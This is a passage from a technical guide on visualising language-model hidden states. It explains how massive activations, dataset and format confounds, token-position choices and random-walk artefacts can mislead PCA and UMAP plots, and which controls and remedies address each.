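Almost any token develops extreme values when it comes first. Ning and colleagues gave LLaMa each token in its vocabulary as the initial token. The vast majority had very long vectors in the middle layers, even though LLaMa's training texts all began with the start marker. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on seven Llama and Qwen models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of tokens developed massive activations in first position, and most of the exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had changed little in training. Tokens rarely developed massive activations later in a text.

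Ning and colleagues found this intriguing because LLaMa, unlike GPT-2, has no learned vector that marks a position. A model can also detect the first token through attention, which takes a weighted average over the current token and earlier ones. The first token can attend only to itself, so the output of attention there is the same linear function of the token's state in every text. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, this function pushes first tokens towards a direction that an early MLP amplifies strongly. Full stops and line breaks can reach the same direction because they attend mostly to themselves in many early attention heads.

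The MLPs in these models multiply two functions of their input, so when the input is large, the output can grow with its square. Tripling such an input gives up to nine times the output. One or two early blocks add the massive values to the residual stream, and late blocks cancel them by adding nearly opposite values.

Researchers disagree about what triggers the amplification. Sun, Canziani and colleagues assume that one of the two functions is nearly linear for the affected tokens. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found this approximately true in only one of six models. They trace the massive values to a single dimension of the normalised vector that enters the MLP. In Llama 3.2 1B this is dimension 894, whose value in one example was 8.8 for the first token and at most about 1 for the others. When they gave the MLP random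 vectors, moving the largest entry to dimension 894 produced massive activations, but moving it to dimension 0 or 1742 did not.

Either way, the hidden states of the affected tokens point in nearly the same direction. In Llama 2 7B, the cosine similarities between them rose to almost 1 once the massive values appeared.

### The link to attention sinks

These tokens usually also act as attention sinks, which receive a large share of the attention regardless of their meaning. The weights in an attention head must add up to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant, and the excess goes to a sink.

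The normalisation before each attention component helps create sinks. Suppose a hidden state in Llama 2 7B contains the values 2,622 and 1,547, which give it a length of about 3,044. RMSNorm rescales it to a length of √4,096 = 64 (ignoring the learned weights). The two massive values become 55 and 33, and an ordinary value of 0.2 becomes 0.004. Almost nothing specific to the token remains, so attention heads receive nearly the same vector in every text and can learn to give it a high score.

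Sun, Chen and colleagues tested how much Llama 2 7B depends on its massive values by changing them in the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero cut average accuracy on five benchmarks from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average over many texts changed almost nothing. So the model needs these values, but they carry very little information about a particular text.

Attention sinks can exist without massive activations. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different normalisation, one design reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 92. Sinks were almost as common as before, and the model predicted text equally well. Other changes to the architecture may not remove these extreme values. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave small models a separate, protected channel for their answers, and the outlier at the start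 token reappeared in that channel.

### How one token can supply most of the variance

Suppose a slice contains 1,000 tokens. The hidden states of 999 of them average to zero and have a mean squared length of 100, so a typical length is 10. The remaining token's hidden state has length 1,000.

The last token moves the overall mean to 1 unit from the origin. Its squared distance from that mean is 999² = 998,001, while those of the other 999 tokens add up to 999 × (100 + 1) = 100,899. One token therefore accounts for 998,001/1,098,900 = 91% of the variance, and PC1 points towards it. On a plot 10 centimetres wide, most of the other tokens lie within about a millimetre of the origin. PC1 explains at least 91% of the variance, which could be mistaken for a good result.

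Variance can be even more concentrated in real models. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that PC1 held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in middle layers. They then refitted PCA without the first position, and again without special tokens such as the start marker. The table gives PC1's share of the variance for Wikipedia texts of up to 128 tokens.

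| Model | All tokens | Without first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.66% | 3.89% | 3.89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.59% | 2.85% | 2.85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no start marker added | 98.24% | 91.25% | 91.25% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.41% | 88.16% | 88.16% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.87% | 99.68% | 99.68% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 76.52% | 66.73% | 14.87% |
| Gemma 2 2B, no start marker added | 8.79% | 8.69% | 8.72% |

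Dropping the first position solves the problem in GPT-2, and in Llama when the input has a start marker. The GPT-2 result also supports the earlier suspicion that the initial token produces most of that model's variance. Dropping the first position hardly helps in Pythia-160M and Qwen, so each model has to be measured to find the right remedy.

The start marker makes a large difference in Llama. *House of Cards* (2024) describes a similar case in Mistral 7B, where the first full stop has massive activations unless the text begins with a start marker, which then has them instead. Adding a start marker may also concentrate the extreme values at one known position in Llama.

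The 66.73% for Gemma is probably an artefact of padding. Software adds filler tokens to short texts so that all texts in a batch have the same length, and some tokenisers put the filler at the front. Delisle and Tan dropped position zero of the array, which would then often hold filler instead of the start marker. This would explain why leaving out special tokens worked so much better, and why dropping position zero left the share at exactly 70.79% with a limit of 512 tokens.

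PC1's share of the variance also depends on the length of the texts, since each text has only one first token. In a separate test on Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan found that this share fell from 88% with 128-token passages to 67% with 512 tokens and 33% with 2,049. In the same model, the share also varied with depth, rising from 5% in the embeddings to 59% after block 2 and 93% after block 3, then dropping to 6% after the final norm. In untrained copies it never rose much above 5%.

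### Rogue dimensions

Some dimensions have large values for nearly every token, and leaving out a few tokens does not help with these. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, called the dimensions that dominate similarity measures "rogue dimensions". They split cosine similarity into one term per dimension,

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ/(‖u‖‖v‖)

and averaged each term over random pairs of tokens. In two late layers of XLNet, a language model from 2019, one of the 768 dimensions contributed at least 99% of the average similarity. As with the shared offset in the UMAP example, one large common value makes otherwise different states look almost identical.

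Rogue dimensions and massive activations partly overlap. In GPT-2, the rogue dimensions responded strongly to the first position and to full stops. But Sun, Chen and colleagues found ten dimensions with large values across many tokens in Llama 2 7B, and none of them had massive activations.

Early studies gave seemingly conflicting results on whether these dimensions affect a model's predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel set individual dimensions to zero in late layers and found that the dominant ones had little effect on the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, disabled two outlier dimensions in every layer of BERT. Its accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another dropped from 84.5% to 58.4%, while disabling two random dimensions changed nothing. The results may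 differ because the studies used different models, and because a change in one late layer can disrupt only the few components after it.

### What each remedy discards

All of these remedies apply to the recorded copy of the hidden states. The model itself should run unchanged.

| Remedy | What it controls | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the first position | Extreme tokens at that position | Those tokens |
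| Drop states above a length limit | Extreme tokens at any position | Those tokens, and any ordinary ones above the limit |
| Remove PC1 | One dominant direction | Every token's coordinate along it |
| Unit length or cosine distance | Very long vectors | All differences in length |
| Standardise dimensions | Dimensions with high variance | The relative scale of the dimensions |
| Clip values | Any extreme value | How far it exceeds the limit |

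A length limit can remove extreme tokens even when their positions are unknown. At layer 7 of Qwen3 8B, Delisle and Tan removed the 0.8% of states that were longer than five times the median, which lowered PC1's share from 99.7% to 2.9%. But the limit needs checking at each layer. At layer 30, a limit of 20 times the median removed nothing and left PC1's share at 75%, while a limit of ten times lowered it to 8%.

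Removing PC1 keeps every token in the plot. With v₁ as the direction of PC1 and μ as the mean, each state becomes

h′ = h − (v₁ · (h − μ))v₁

Running PCA again on the same states then gives the old PC2 and PC3, so a researcher can plot those two but needs to recalculate their shares of variance. At layer 3 of Pythia-160M, PC2 held only 0.81% of the total variance but 11% of what remained without PC1. An extreme token may now appear in the middle of the plot and look like an average token, as the distant one in the worked example would.

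Removing PC1 loses little information about the content of a text. Delisle and Tan trained linear classifiers to recognise sentiment, emotion and news topics from hidden states averaged over each text. In GPT-2, average accuracy was 80.02% with PC1 and 80.04% without it. But if a researcher has already dropped the extreme tokens, the new PC1 is an ordinary direction, and removing it may discard some of that information.

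Scaling each state to unit length reduces the extreme token's share of the total squared length in the worked example from 91% to 0.1%. It does not help with rogue dimensions, because two states that have the same very large value in one dimension still nearly coincide after scaling. Cosine distance has the same limitation, and it did not prevent the outliers in the UMAP plots of LLaMa.

Standardising works badly when the fit set includes extreme tokens. Suppose a dimension has a standard deviation of 1 among ordinary tokens, and one token in 1,000 has a value of 1,000. The overall standard deviation is then 31.6. Dividing by it shrinks the standard deviation among ordinary tokens to about 0.03 and still leaves the extreme token 31.6 standard deviations from the mean. It is better to compute the mean and standard deviation without the extreme tokens, then clip those tokens if they need to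 appear in the plot.

Standardising is the best-supported remedy for rogue dimensions. Timkey and van Schijndel compared similarities between word vectors with human ratings. Standardising improved the match in nearly every layer of all four models, and late layers then matched the ratings about as well as middle layers. Subtracting the mean alone failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions also had very high variance. Removing the top seven principal components failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Replacing each value by its rank within the vector helped everywhere, though often less than standardising.

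A check for extreme values in one layer does not apply to other layers. Chakraborty and colleagues report that their model rankings stayed the same when they gave outlier dimensions less weight, but those rankings use last-layer states, where massive activations have mostly disappeared. Massive activations could still be a cause of the dip in participation ratio in the middle layers.

A practical first step is to list the hidden states with the largest norms, along with their tokens and positions, and to compute the share of variance that PC1 explains with and without them. If the share falls sharply without them, dropping those tokens is the simplest remedy. If it stays high, the next step is to check which dimensions have the largest weights in PC1.

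### When the extreme tokens are the subject

Researchers who study attention sinks or the start marker need to keep the extreme tokens. Scaling vectors to unit length keeps these tokens but hides the layers where their massive values appear and disappear. Sun, Canziani and colleagues plotted the three largest magnitudes against depth, which shows the sharp rise, the long plateau and the fall near the end. A logarithmic scale allows the same graph to show ordinary tokens too. A table of cosine similarities between the extreme tokens before and after the rise shows their convergence on one direction more clearly than a projection does.

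Removing the dominant direction can also erase differences that matter for other questions. Delisle and Tan used hidden states from Llama 3.1 8B to predict surprisal, a measure of how improbable the next token was under the model. A linear model explained 55% of the variance with PC1 and 19% without it. PC1 probably helps because it identifies the start marker, after which the next token is hard to predict. In BERT, Puccetti and colleagues found that the values in two outlier dimensions correlate with how often a token occurred in the training data, so a plot that omits those dimensions may hide differences between common and rare tokens.

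## Which texts and token positions to project

Two groups of hidden states can separate in a plot because they differ in the property a researcher is studying, or because one group's texts are longer, come from another source or end in a different punctuation mark. The choice of texts and tokens determines which of these explanations the researcher can rule out from the plot.

### Four kinds of text

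A broad corpus such as Wikipedia or PG-19 suits exploration because it shows how a model organises ordinary writing. However, particular clusters are hard to explain with such a corpus because topic, author and vocabulary vary together.

The texts in a matched pair differ in one property and are otherwise as similar as possible. *From Stories to Features* used a language model to write a shared setup and then two stories from it, one showing a concept such as honesty and the other showing its opposite. This produced 1,000 stories per side for each of 1,036 concepts and cost about $500 in total. The direction for a concept is the difference between the means of the two sides.

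Separating the two sides takes far fewer texts than finding a stable direction. With 8 stories per side, the direction ranked a new story with the concept above one without it 81% to 93% of the time, depending on the model. But two directions computed from different sets of 8 stories had a cosine similarity of 0.39 to 0.47, compared with 0.91 to 0.93 for sets of 128. A plot based on a few pairs can therefore separate the groups well along an axis that another sample would not reproduce.

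Task prompts insert different items into the same template. *Gaze Heads* (2026) asked a vision-language model about each of six panels in 500 picture strips. It recorded the hidden state at the final colon of every prompt, so differences in the final token could not explain any separation between the points. In PCA plots, the points for the six panels overlapped before layer 15, formed separate clusters around layers 20 to 28 and merged again after layer 30. The clusters lay in order from panel 1 to panel 6. *Gaze Heads* interprets this as a representation of position in the picture, but the panel number in the prompt could produce the same order.

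Researchers can also project single tokens without any context. *Visualizing BERT's context-free embeddings* plots all of the roughly 30,000 vectors in BERT's embedding table. In the PCA plot, a cluster at the edge consists of numbers. In the UMAP plot, tokens for years form a long curve. These plots cover the whole vocabulary, but in later layers a token's state changes with its context, so researchers can only plot a sample.

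Ning and colleagues ran each token through every block on its own. A token run this way is in first position, and its hidden state usually has a very large norm in the middle layers. A plot of those layers would mostly show what first tokens have in common, so the embeddings are better for comparing words.

### Conclusions that change with the dataset

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed that a direction can seem to have a clear meaning in one dataset and a different one in another. They used BERT's last-layer state at the opening [CLS] token, which can draw on the whole sentence. They took one dimension at a time, read the ten sentences with the highest values, and looked for a shared pattern.

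For dimension 221, the top sentences from Quora, a question-and-answer site, were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described dated historical events, and those from novels described characters taking things out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. On average, a dimension showed 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

Random directions had the same problem. Both annotators found a pattern in 82% of the top-ten lists for random directions and 80% of those for single dimensions, compared with 14% of random sets of sentences. This matters for projections because PC1 is also a direction, and researchers often choose a name for it by reading the texts at its two ends.

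Part of the explanation is that each dataset occupies its own region of the space. Both a UMAP plot and a linear classifier separated all four. Sentences close together also tend to resemble one another, so those at the far end of almost any direction look like a coherent group. Not every pattern is an illusion, since Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some directions along which a word became steadily more common in several datasets. An easy way to check a pattern is to read the sentences at the ends of the same axis in a second dataset.

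Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found a similar problem with prompts that contain exactly the same task. Noël examined a common method for measuring whether a model can distinguish a test from ordinary use. The method takes the difference of means between prompts framed as an evaluation and prompts framed as ordinary use, then scores how well this direction separates a different set of prompts. Noël wrote six framings of each kind and computed a direction for each of the 36 pairs.

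Directions had a cosine similarity of 0.9995 when they came from the same two framings but different tasks, and 0.37 when the framings differed. Changing just the ordinary-use framing moved the correlation between score and model size from +0.94 to −0.82 across four Qwen2.5 models. Four models is a small sample, but each framing gave much the same trend when Noël repeated the calculation on separate halves of the scoring prompts.

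Agreement between two halves of a dataset is weak evidence that an axis represents the intended concept, because both halves may share the same wording. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic, and argues that unrelated features are unlikely to affect the resulting direction. The matching helps, but the direction could still depend on how those 16 pairs refer to a test.

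In *From Stories to Features*, the directions hardly changed across five prompt formats, with average similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. This seems to contradict Noël, but both stories in each pair had the same surrounding text, which mostly cancelled in the subtraction. In Noël's experiment, the surrounding text was what differed between the two sides.

### Format, wording and length

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated the purpose of a prompt from its format. A standard probe is trained on benchmark questions and casual user requests, which differ in both purpose and format. Devbunova added user requests rewritten as benchmark questions, and used opening lines from a dialogue benchmark as casual evaluation prompts. The table shows how often probes at layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B classified each kind of prompt as an evaluation.

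| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Dialogue lines from a benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Casual user requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had learned to detect the benchmark format. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so formal language was not the cause.

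The second probe's success is less convincing. It classified every opening line of a dialogue as an evaluation, although such lines give little sign that they belong to a test. The probe may have learned to recognise the four sources, since its training and test prompts came from the same ones. Leaving one source out of the training data would check this.

Prompt format is easy to detect from hidden states even when the task stays the same. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) ran 31 tasks through Llama 2 7B in ten formats each. A classifier given the first 100 principal components of the last token's state identified the format with at least 98% accuracy on every task. If one class of prompts mostly uses one format, a plot can separate the classes by format alone.

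Wording can be just as revealing. Noël trained a classifier on word counts from the prompts that earlier studies had used for scoring. It ranked an evaluation prompt above an ordinary one 99.3% of the time without using hidden states. Ranking by prompt length alone was correct 59.5% of the time on these prompts and 79.9% of the time on a dataset of harmful and harmless instructions.

The benchmark questions in Devbunova's data had a median length of 248 characters, while the casual requests had a median of 113. Devbunova balanced the two by drawing equal numbers of prompts from each range of lengths. A researcher can colour the points in any plot by length, source and format as well as by the concept. If length, source or format matches the groups as well as the concept does, the researcher cannot tell from the plot which property separates them.

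### What a causal model can know at each token

GPT-2 and LLaMA are causal models, in which later words cannot affect a token's state. In "The bank was steep" and "The bank was closed", the states at "bank" are identical in every layer. A plot of these states cannot separate riverbanks from financial banks unless the clue comes earlier in the text. BERT also uses later words, so a study of word senses in BERT may not apply to a causal model.

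| Recorded state | Text the model can have used | Suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Every token | Everything up to each token | Exploring what groups together |
| Last token of the prompt | The whole prompt | Comparing prompts or expected replies |
| Last piece of a split word | Everything up to the end of the word | Comparing words |
| End of a sentence | Everything up to that point | Comparing statements |
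| Mean over a span | A different amount at each token | Comparing topics or styles |

*PoolBench* (2026), which compares ways of turning a text's hidden states into one vector, also lists the first token's state as an option. This can work in BERT, but in a causal model that puts the same start marker before every text, the first state is always the same, so all the texts would project to the same point.

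If a plot includes every token, frequent words supply most of the points. Tokens from the same text are also not independent, so a thousand tokens from each of ten books still provide evidence about only ten books.

Projecting only the last token's hidden state gives each text one point, but that point's position may depend mostly on which token comes last. If some prompts end in a question mark and others in a full stop, the plot may separate them by punctuation. Ending every prompt with the same token, such as the colon in *Gaze Heads*, avoids this.

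When the tokeniser splits a word, the last piece is usually the best one to project. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) uses the example of "unhappiness", split into "un", "h" and "appiness". Attention brings information from the first two pieces to the third, and MLPs then retrieve a representation of the whole word. But in that study, 23% of split words were never successfully decoded from their last piece. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) describes research that places this process in the early to middle layers, so a plot of the first layers may show only the fragment "appiness".

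The end of a sentence is a useful position when a model answers and then drifts off topic or repeats itself. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that this drift and repetition often degrade the hidden state at the final token, so it uses the last token of the first generated sentence instead. It cites earlier work that got better results from the answer tokens, but finding those tokens requires knowing the correct answer or using another model. In Llama 2 7B, the first full stop can have massive activations, so a researcher who uses sentence ends needs to check for them.

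### Averaging tokens into one vector

The mean over a span gives every token equal weight, so it weakens anything that only a few tokens express. If four tokens score 0, 0, 0 and 8 for a concept, the mean is 2. Max pooling, which takes the highest value in each dimension, gives 8, but it is more sensitive to outliers and can combine values from tokens that are far apart.

*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compared these options on sentences about environmental, social and governance issues. The last token worked best for environmental content, and max pooling worked best for social and governance content.

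In a causal model, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and those before it, so a mean over all tokens includes early states that reflect little of the text. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) describes two ways to address this: weighting the tokens by position, and changing the model so that each hidden state can also depend on later tokens. The second is less suitable for a plot meant to explain the original model, because it changes the hidden states being plotted.

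Averaging hidden states over tokens can also separate texts by length. Suppose the first token's state has a norm of 1,000, as in the earlier example of massive activations. It adds a vector of norm 50 to the mean of a 20-token text, but only 10 to the mean of a 100-token text. PC1 could then sort the texts by length even if their other tokens were similar. *From Stories to Features* leaves out the first 50 tokens of every story, which also prevents this problem.

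*The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) notes that when a mean works better than the last token, the gain could come from one region of the text or from combining several. Averaging the beginning, middle and end separately would help distinguish these cases.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different positions

Hidden states at nearby tokens can emphasise different information, even when each token has access to the whole instruction. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether chat models distinguish a harmful instruction from one they will refuse. It compares the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the template tokens that mark the end of the user's turn.

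Models mostly refuse harmful instructions and accept harmless ones, so a plot of typical cases would show two clusters without revealing whether harmfulness or refusal caused them. Zhao and colleagues therefore defined one cluster from refused harmful instructions and another from accepted harmless ones. They then checked which cluster the exceptions (accepted harmful instructions and refused harmless ones) were closer to.

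| Instruction | At the end of the instruction | At the end of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Closer to refused harmful | Closer to accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Closer to accepted harmless | Closer to refused harmful |

The hidden states tended to group by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and by refusal at the end of the template. Zhao and colleagues reported that the directions for harmfulness and refusal in Llama 2 had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Models also refused less often when the template tokens after the instruction were missing, which suggests that these tokens help produce the refusal.

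Projecting a position even one token off could lead a researcher to a different conclusion. The post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* reports that, of the neighbouring positions tested, only the last token of the instruction showed the pattern expected for harmfulness.

They also tested whether the two directions have different effects. After each instruction, they asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm, and it had to answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless instructions, adding the harmfulness direction to the hidden states changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

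The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than trigger a refusal. The second is weaker evidence that the model's judgement stayed the same. Zhao and colleagues think the refusal direction directly promotes words of refusal, and "No" is one of them, so the answer could have stayed "No" even if the judgement had changed.

### Separating position, text and remainder

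If every text has the same number of tokens, a researcher can measure how much of the variation comes from position and how much from the text. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, divide the hidden state of text c at position t into four parts:

h(c, t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c, t)

Here μ is the mean of all the states. The position part, pos(t), is the mean state at position t minus μ, and the context part, ctx(c), is the mean state of text c minus μ. The remainder, resid(c, t), is the state at position t of text c minus μ, pos(t) and ctx(c).

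The example below has two texts, two positions and one dimension.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Text B | 5 | 11 | 8 |
| Mean | 3 | 7 | 5 |

The position parts are −2 and 2, and the context parts are −3 and 3. For text B at position 2, this gives 5 + 2 + 3 = 10, so the remainder is 1. The other remainders are −1 for text B at position 1, and 1 and −1 for text A at positions 1 and 2. The remainders are not zero because the value rises by 6 from position 1 to position 2 in text B but only by 2 in text A.

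The squared distances from the overall mean add up to 56. Position accounts for 16 of this (29%), context for 36 (64%) and the remainder for 4 (7%). The same calculation applies to every dimension of real hidden states.

Information about individual words mostly ends up in the remainder, because different texts have different words at the same position. Song and Zhong acknowledge that the remainder is "not negligible", but they mainly study the other parts. When they used several passages from each document, they found that the context parts clustered by document, so a cluster that looks like a topic may come from a single document.

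### Spirals of position means

In GPT-2, the mean hidden states at each position form a smooth curve, often a spiral, when plotted with PCA. Song and Zhong found similar structure in other models, and in BLOOM it remained even when the input was random tokens.

One measure of the position part's size is its spread along its own main direction, divided by the spread of all the centred states along their main direction. Averaged over layers, this ratio was 0.84 for GPT-2 and 0.14 for Llama 2 on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. In GPT-2 it was 0.97 or higher from the embeddings through block 8, then fell to 0.08 at the last layer.

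This ratio differs from position's share of the variance. In the worked example, the ratio would be √(16/56) = 0.53, although position accounts for 29% of the variance. A ratio near 1 means that PC1 mostly shows position. But Delisle and Tan found that PC1 accounted for only about 4% of the variance in GPT-2 when the first token was excluded. Position could therefore dominate a plot of GPT-2's middle layers while explaining little of the total variance.

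For GPT-2, prompt length is also a serious confounder. If two groups of prompts differ in length, their last tokens are at different positions, and the groups may separate for that reason alone.

The figure for Llama 2 is harder to interpret. Song and Zhong also report the ratio of the position means' total variance to their variance along the main direction. This ratio would be 2 for a circle, and it is about 1.9 in most layers of GPT-2. In Llama 2 it is between 1.00 and 1.05 in nearly all layers after the embeddings, so the position means lie almost on a straight line.

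Massive activations may be responsible. Song and Zhong removed the first token, but Llama 2 7B can also have massive activations at the first full stop or line break, which is more likely to occur at some positions than others. These tokens would affect both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio, so 0.14 may be a poor guide to position in ordinary tokens. Repeating the measurement without the states with the largest norms would show whether this is the case.

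Ning and colleagues also found a helix in GPT-2. Their plots suggested that position occupies many dimensions in GPT-2 and few in LLaMa. Song and Zhong's estimates are much closer together, averaging about 11 dimensions for GPT-2 and 9 for Llama 2. The methods also differ, since Ning and colleagues averaged over blocks and scaled the states to unit length. The plots could differ because LLaMa's later position dimensions are weak, even if it has nearly as many as GPT-2.

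Ning and colleagues could not determine whether the tail of early positions in their LLaMa plots comes from how the model encodes position or from attention averaging over more and more tokens. The second explanation is plausible because, if attention weighted all available tokens equally, a new token would have a weight of 1/10 at the tenth position and 1/1,000 at the thousandth. States would then change quickly at first and settle later, as they do in the plots.

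### What averages remove

| Average over | What remains | What disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | Overall mean and position part | Differences between texts |
| Positions | Overall mean and context part | Word order and individual words |
| Layers | What the states share across layers | Changes with depth |

When Ning and colleagues averaged over texts, the plot of each GPT-2 layer showed the wave formed by the model's position vectors. When they averaged over positions, the wave disappeared and each layer had one point per text. Both plots are accurate, but a reader who saw only the second might conclude that position had no effect.

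Averages also hide how widely the individual states spread. In the worked example, the individual values at positions 1 and 2 overlap, although the position means, 3 and 7, look clearly separate. Text B has a value of 5 at position 1, which is higher than text A's value of 3 at position 2.

This effect grows with the number of texts in each average. Suppose that along one axis, two groups of states have means 2 apart and each group has a standard deviation of 4. Averages of 64 independent states then have a standard deviation of 4/√64 = 0.5. If the states are normally distributed, a line halfway between the groups puts 98% of the averages on the correct side, but only 60% of the individual states.

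Plotting a sample of individual states behind the averages makes this visible. For the same reason, Ning and colleagues' UMAP plots of individual attention and MLP outputs are better evidence that the two kinds of output separate than their PCA plots of averages.

Subtracting the position part removes the effect of position without hiding the spread. In the worked example, text A's values change from 1 and 3 to 3 and 1, and text B's from 5 and 11 to 7 and 9. All four values remain in the plot, and the gap between A's highest value and B's lowest grows from 2 to 4. This works less well for prompts with a fixed template, because each template word always appears at the same position, so subtracting the position part also removes that word's contribution.

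## Drawing a path through layers or generated tokens

A path joins successive hidden states with a line, preserving their order, which averaging over positions or layers discards. A path through layers follows one token from its embedding to the last block. A path through tokens stays at one layer and moves along the text, often through a response in which the model reasons step by step.

A line drawn through layers traces how one token's hidden state changes. Each step is the vector that a block added to the residual stream. If the line runs through generated tokens instead, it connects separate states, one per token, so neighbouring points can lie far apart just because one token is a comma and the next is a number.

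### Choices in building a path

A path through a response can start at the last token of the prompt or at the first generated token. Subtracting each path's first state from all of its states makes every path begin at the origin, so their directions are easier to compare. But the subtraction also makes the paths fan out from one point, whatever the model does.

Each step in the path can be a layer, a token or a sentence. A path with sentence steps usually uses the state at the last token of each sentence, so it has far fewer points than a path through every token and omits most of the jumps between individual words.

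The method of centring determines whether the plot shows differences between responses or changes within them. Suppose two responses have the values 1, 2, 3 and 11, 12, 13 along one axis. Subtracting the overall mean, 7, keeps them 10 apart, and 97% of the variance is between the responses. Subtracting each response's own mean turns both into −1, 0, 1, which removes the difference between them and shows the movement they share.

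Responses also differ in length, and long ones have more influence on the axes unless the researcher draws the same number of states from each. Averaging paths by token number leaves only the long responses at token 500, so a bend in the average path may come from short responses dropping out. Measuring progress as a percentage of each response avoids this. Picking the nearest recorded state at each percentage is safer than interpolating, because the midpoint of two independent states has half their variance.

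### Why a random walk looks organised

Researchers have also used PCA to plot how a neural network's weights change during training, and noticed that two components held most of the variance. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what the same plot would show for a random walk, which adds an independent random step each time:

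x_t = x_{t−1} + ξ_t

If the walk is long and has far more dimensions than steps, component k holds a share of the variance equal to

6/(π²k²)

For a random walk, PC1 holds 61% of the variance, PC2 15% and PC3 7%. The first twelve components together hold about 95%, even in 10,000 dimensions.

A walk of three steps is enough to show the effect. If each step has length 1 and goes in a new direction, the states are (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). PCA places them at (−0.85, 0.35), (−0.35, −0.35), (0.35, −0.35) and (0.85, 0.35). The plotted path forms a U, and PC1 holds 68% of the variance, although every step was at right angles to the others.

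Random walks in thousands of dimensions all produce practically the same PCA plot because their steps are nearly perpendicular to one another. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between two states is therefore about the number of steps between them times the squared step length. This holds for every such walk, and PCA's layout depends only on the distances between points.

The shape follows from treating the sequence of steps as a mixture of slow and fast waves. Random steps contain all of these waves about equally. Adding up the steps enlarges the slow waves most, because a slow wave moves the walk in one direction for many steps before reversing. A wave that completes k half-cycles over the walk gets an amplitude proportional to 1/k and a variance proportional to 1/k². PCA puts the largest variance first, so PC1 is the slowest wave. Dividing each 1/k² by the total, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … =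 π²/6, gives the shares above.

On component k, the walk's coordinate after t of n steps is

z_k(t) = √(2λ_k/n) cos(πkt/n)

where λ_k is the component's eigenvalue. Plotting two of these waves against each other gives a Lissajous curve, the figure a point traces when its two coordinates oscillate at different rates. PC1 against PC2 is a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the difference between the predicted and actual coordinates was mostly thinner than the plotted line.

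So a smooth arc with 60% of the variance on PC1 is not evidence of structure in the model. Even a higher share may mean little, because if every random step also includes the same small push, PC1 will pick out the direction of that push. In a walk of 1,000 steps, a push 4.5% as long as the random part of each step accounts for half of the total variance.

### Where hidden states differ from a random walk

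The random walk is a reasonable comparison for paths through layers, since the residual stream is a running sum. The small number of layers hardly affects the comparison, as PC1's expected share of the variance is still 61.5% with 13 states. Step length matters more, because steps tend to grow with depth and the last few blocks can stretch the curve. The steps are also not independent. At tokens with massive activations, for example, late blocks cancel what early blocks added.

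For paths through tokens, a better model is a walk with a pull towards the centre:

x_t = (1 − α)x_{t−1} + ξ_t

With α = 0 this is the random walk, and with α = 1 each state is independent of the one before. For values in between, the path behaves like a random walk for about 1/(α(2 − α)) steps and then wanders at a nearly constant distance from the centre. With α = 0.1, the random-walk behaviour lasts about five steps, and the Lissajous curves were no longer recognisable in simulations of 1,000 steps.

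A smooth curve through individual tokens is therefore more surprising than one through layers, but it still doesn't have to come from reasoning. In GPT-2, the mean hidden states at each position form a smooth curve of their own, so the position component needs to be subtracted first. Very long responses also break the assumption that all steps are perpendicular to each other, since 10,000 steps cannot be mutually perpendicular in 4,096 dimensions.

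### Controls for paths

| Control | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk with matched steps | Length of each step | Directions and their order |
| Real steps in random order | Start, end and every step | Order of the steps |
| Real states in random order | Every state | Order of the states |
| Axes fitted to other data | The path itself | The fit of the axes to this path |

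Shuffling the steps is a suitable control for paths through layers. The researcher repeatedly adds the same steps to the start state in a different order, then checks whether the real path's shape or PC1's share of the variance is unusual compared with the shuffled paths. The shuffled paths start and end where the real one does, so this control cannot show whether the overall movement is meaningful. Reversing the sign of randomly chosen steps removes that movement too.

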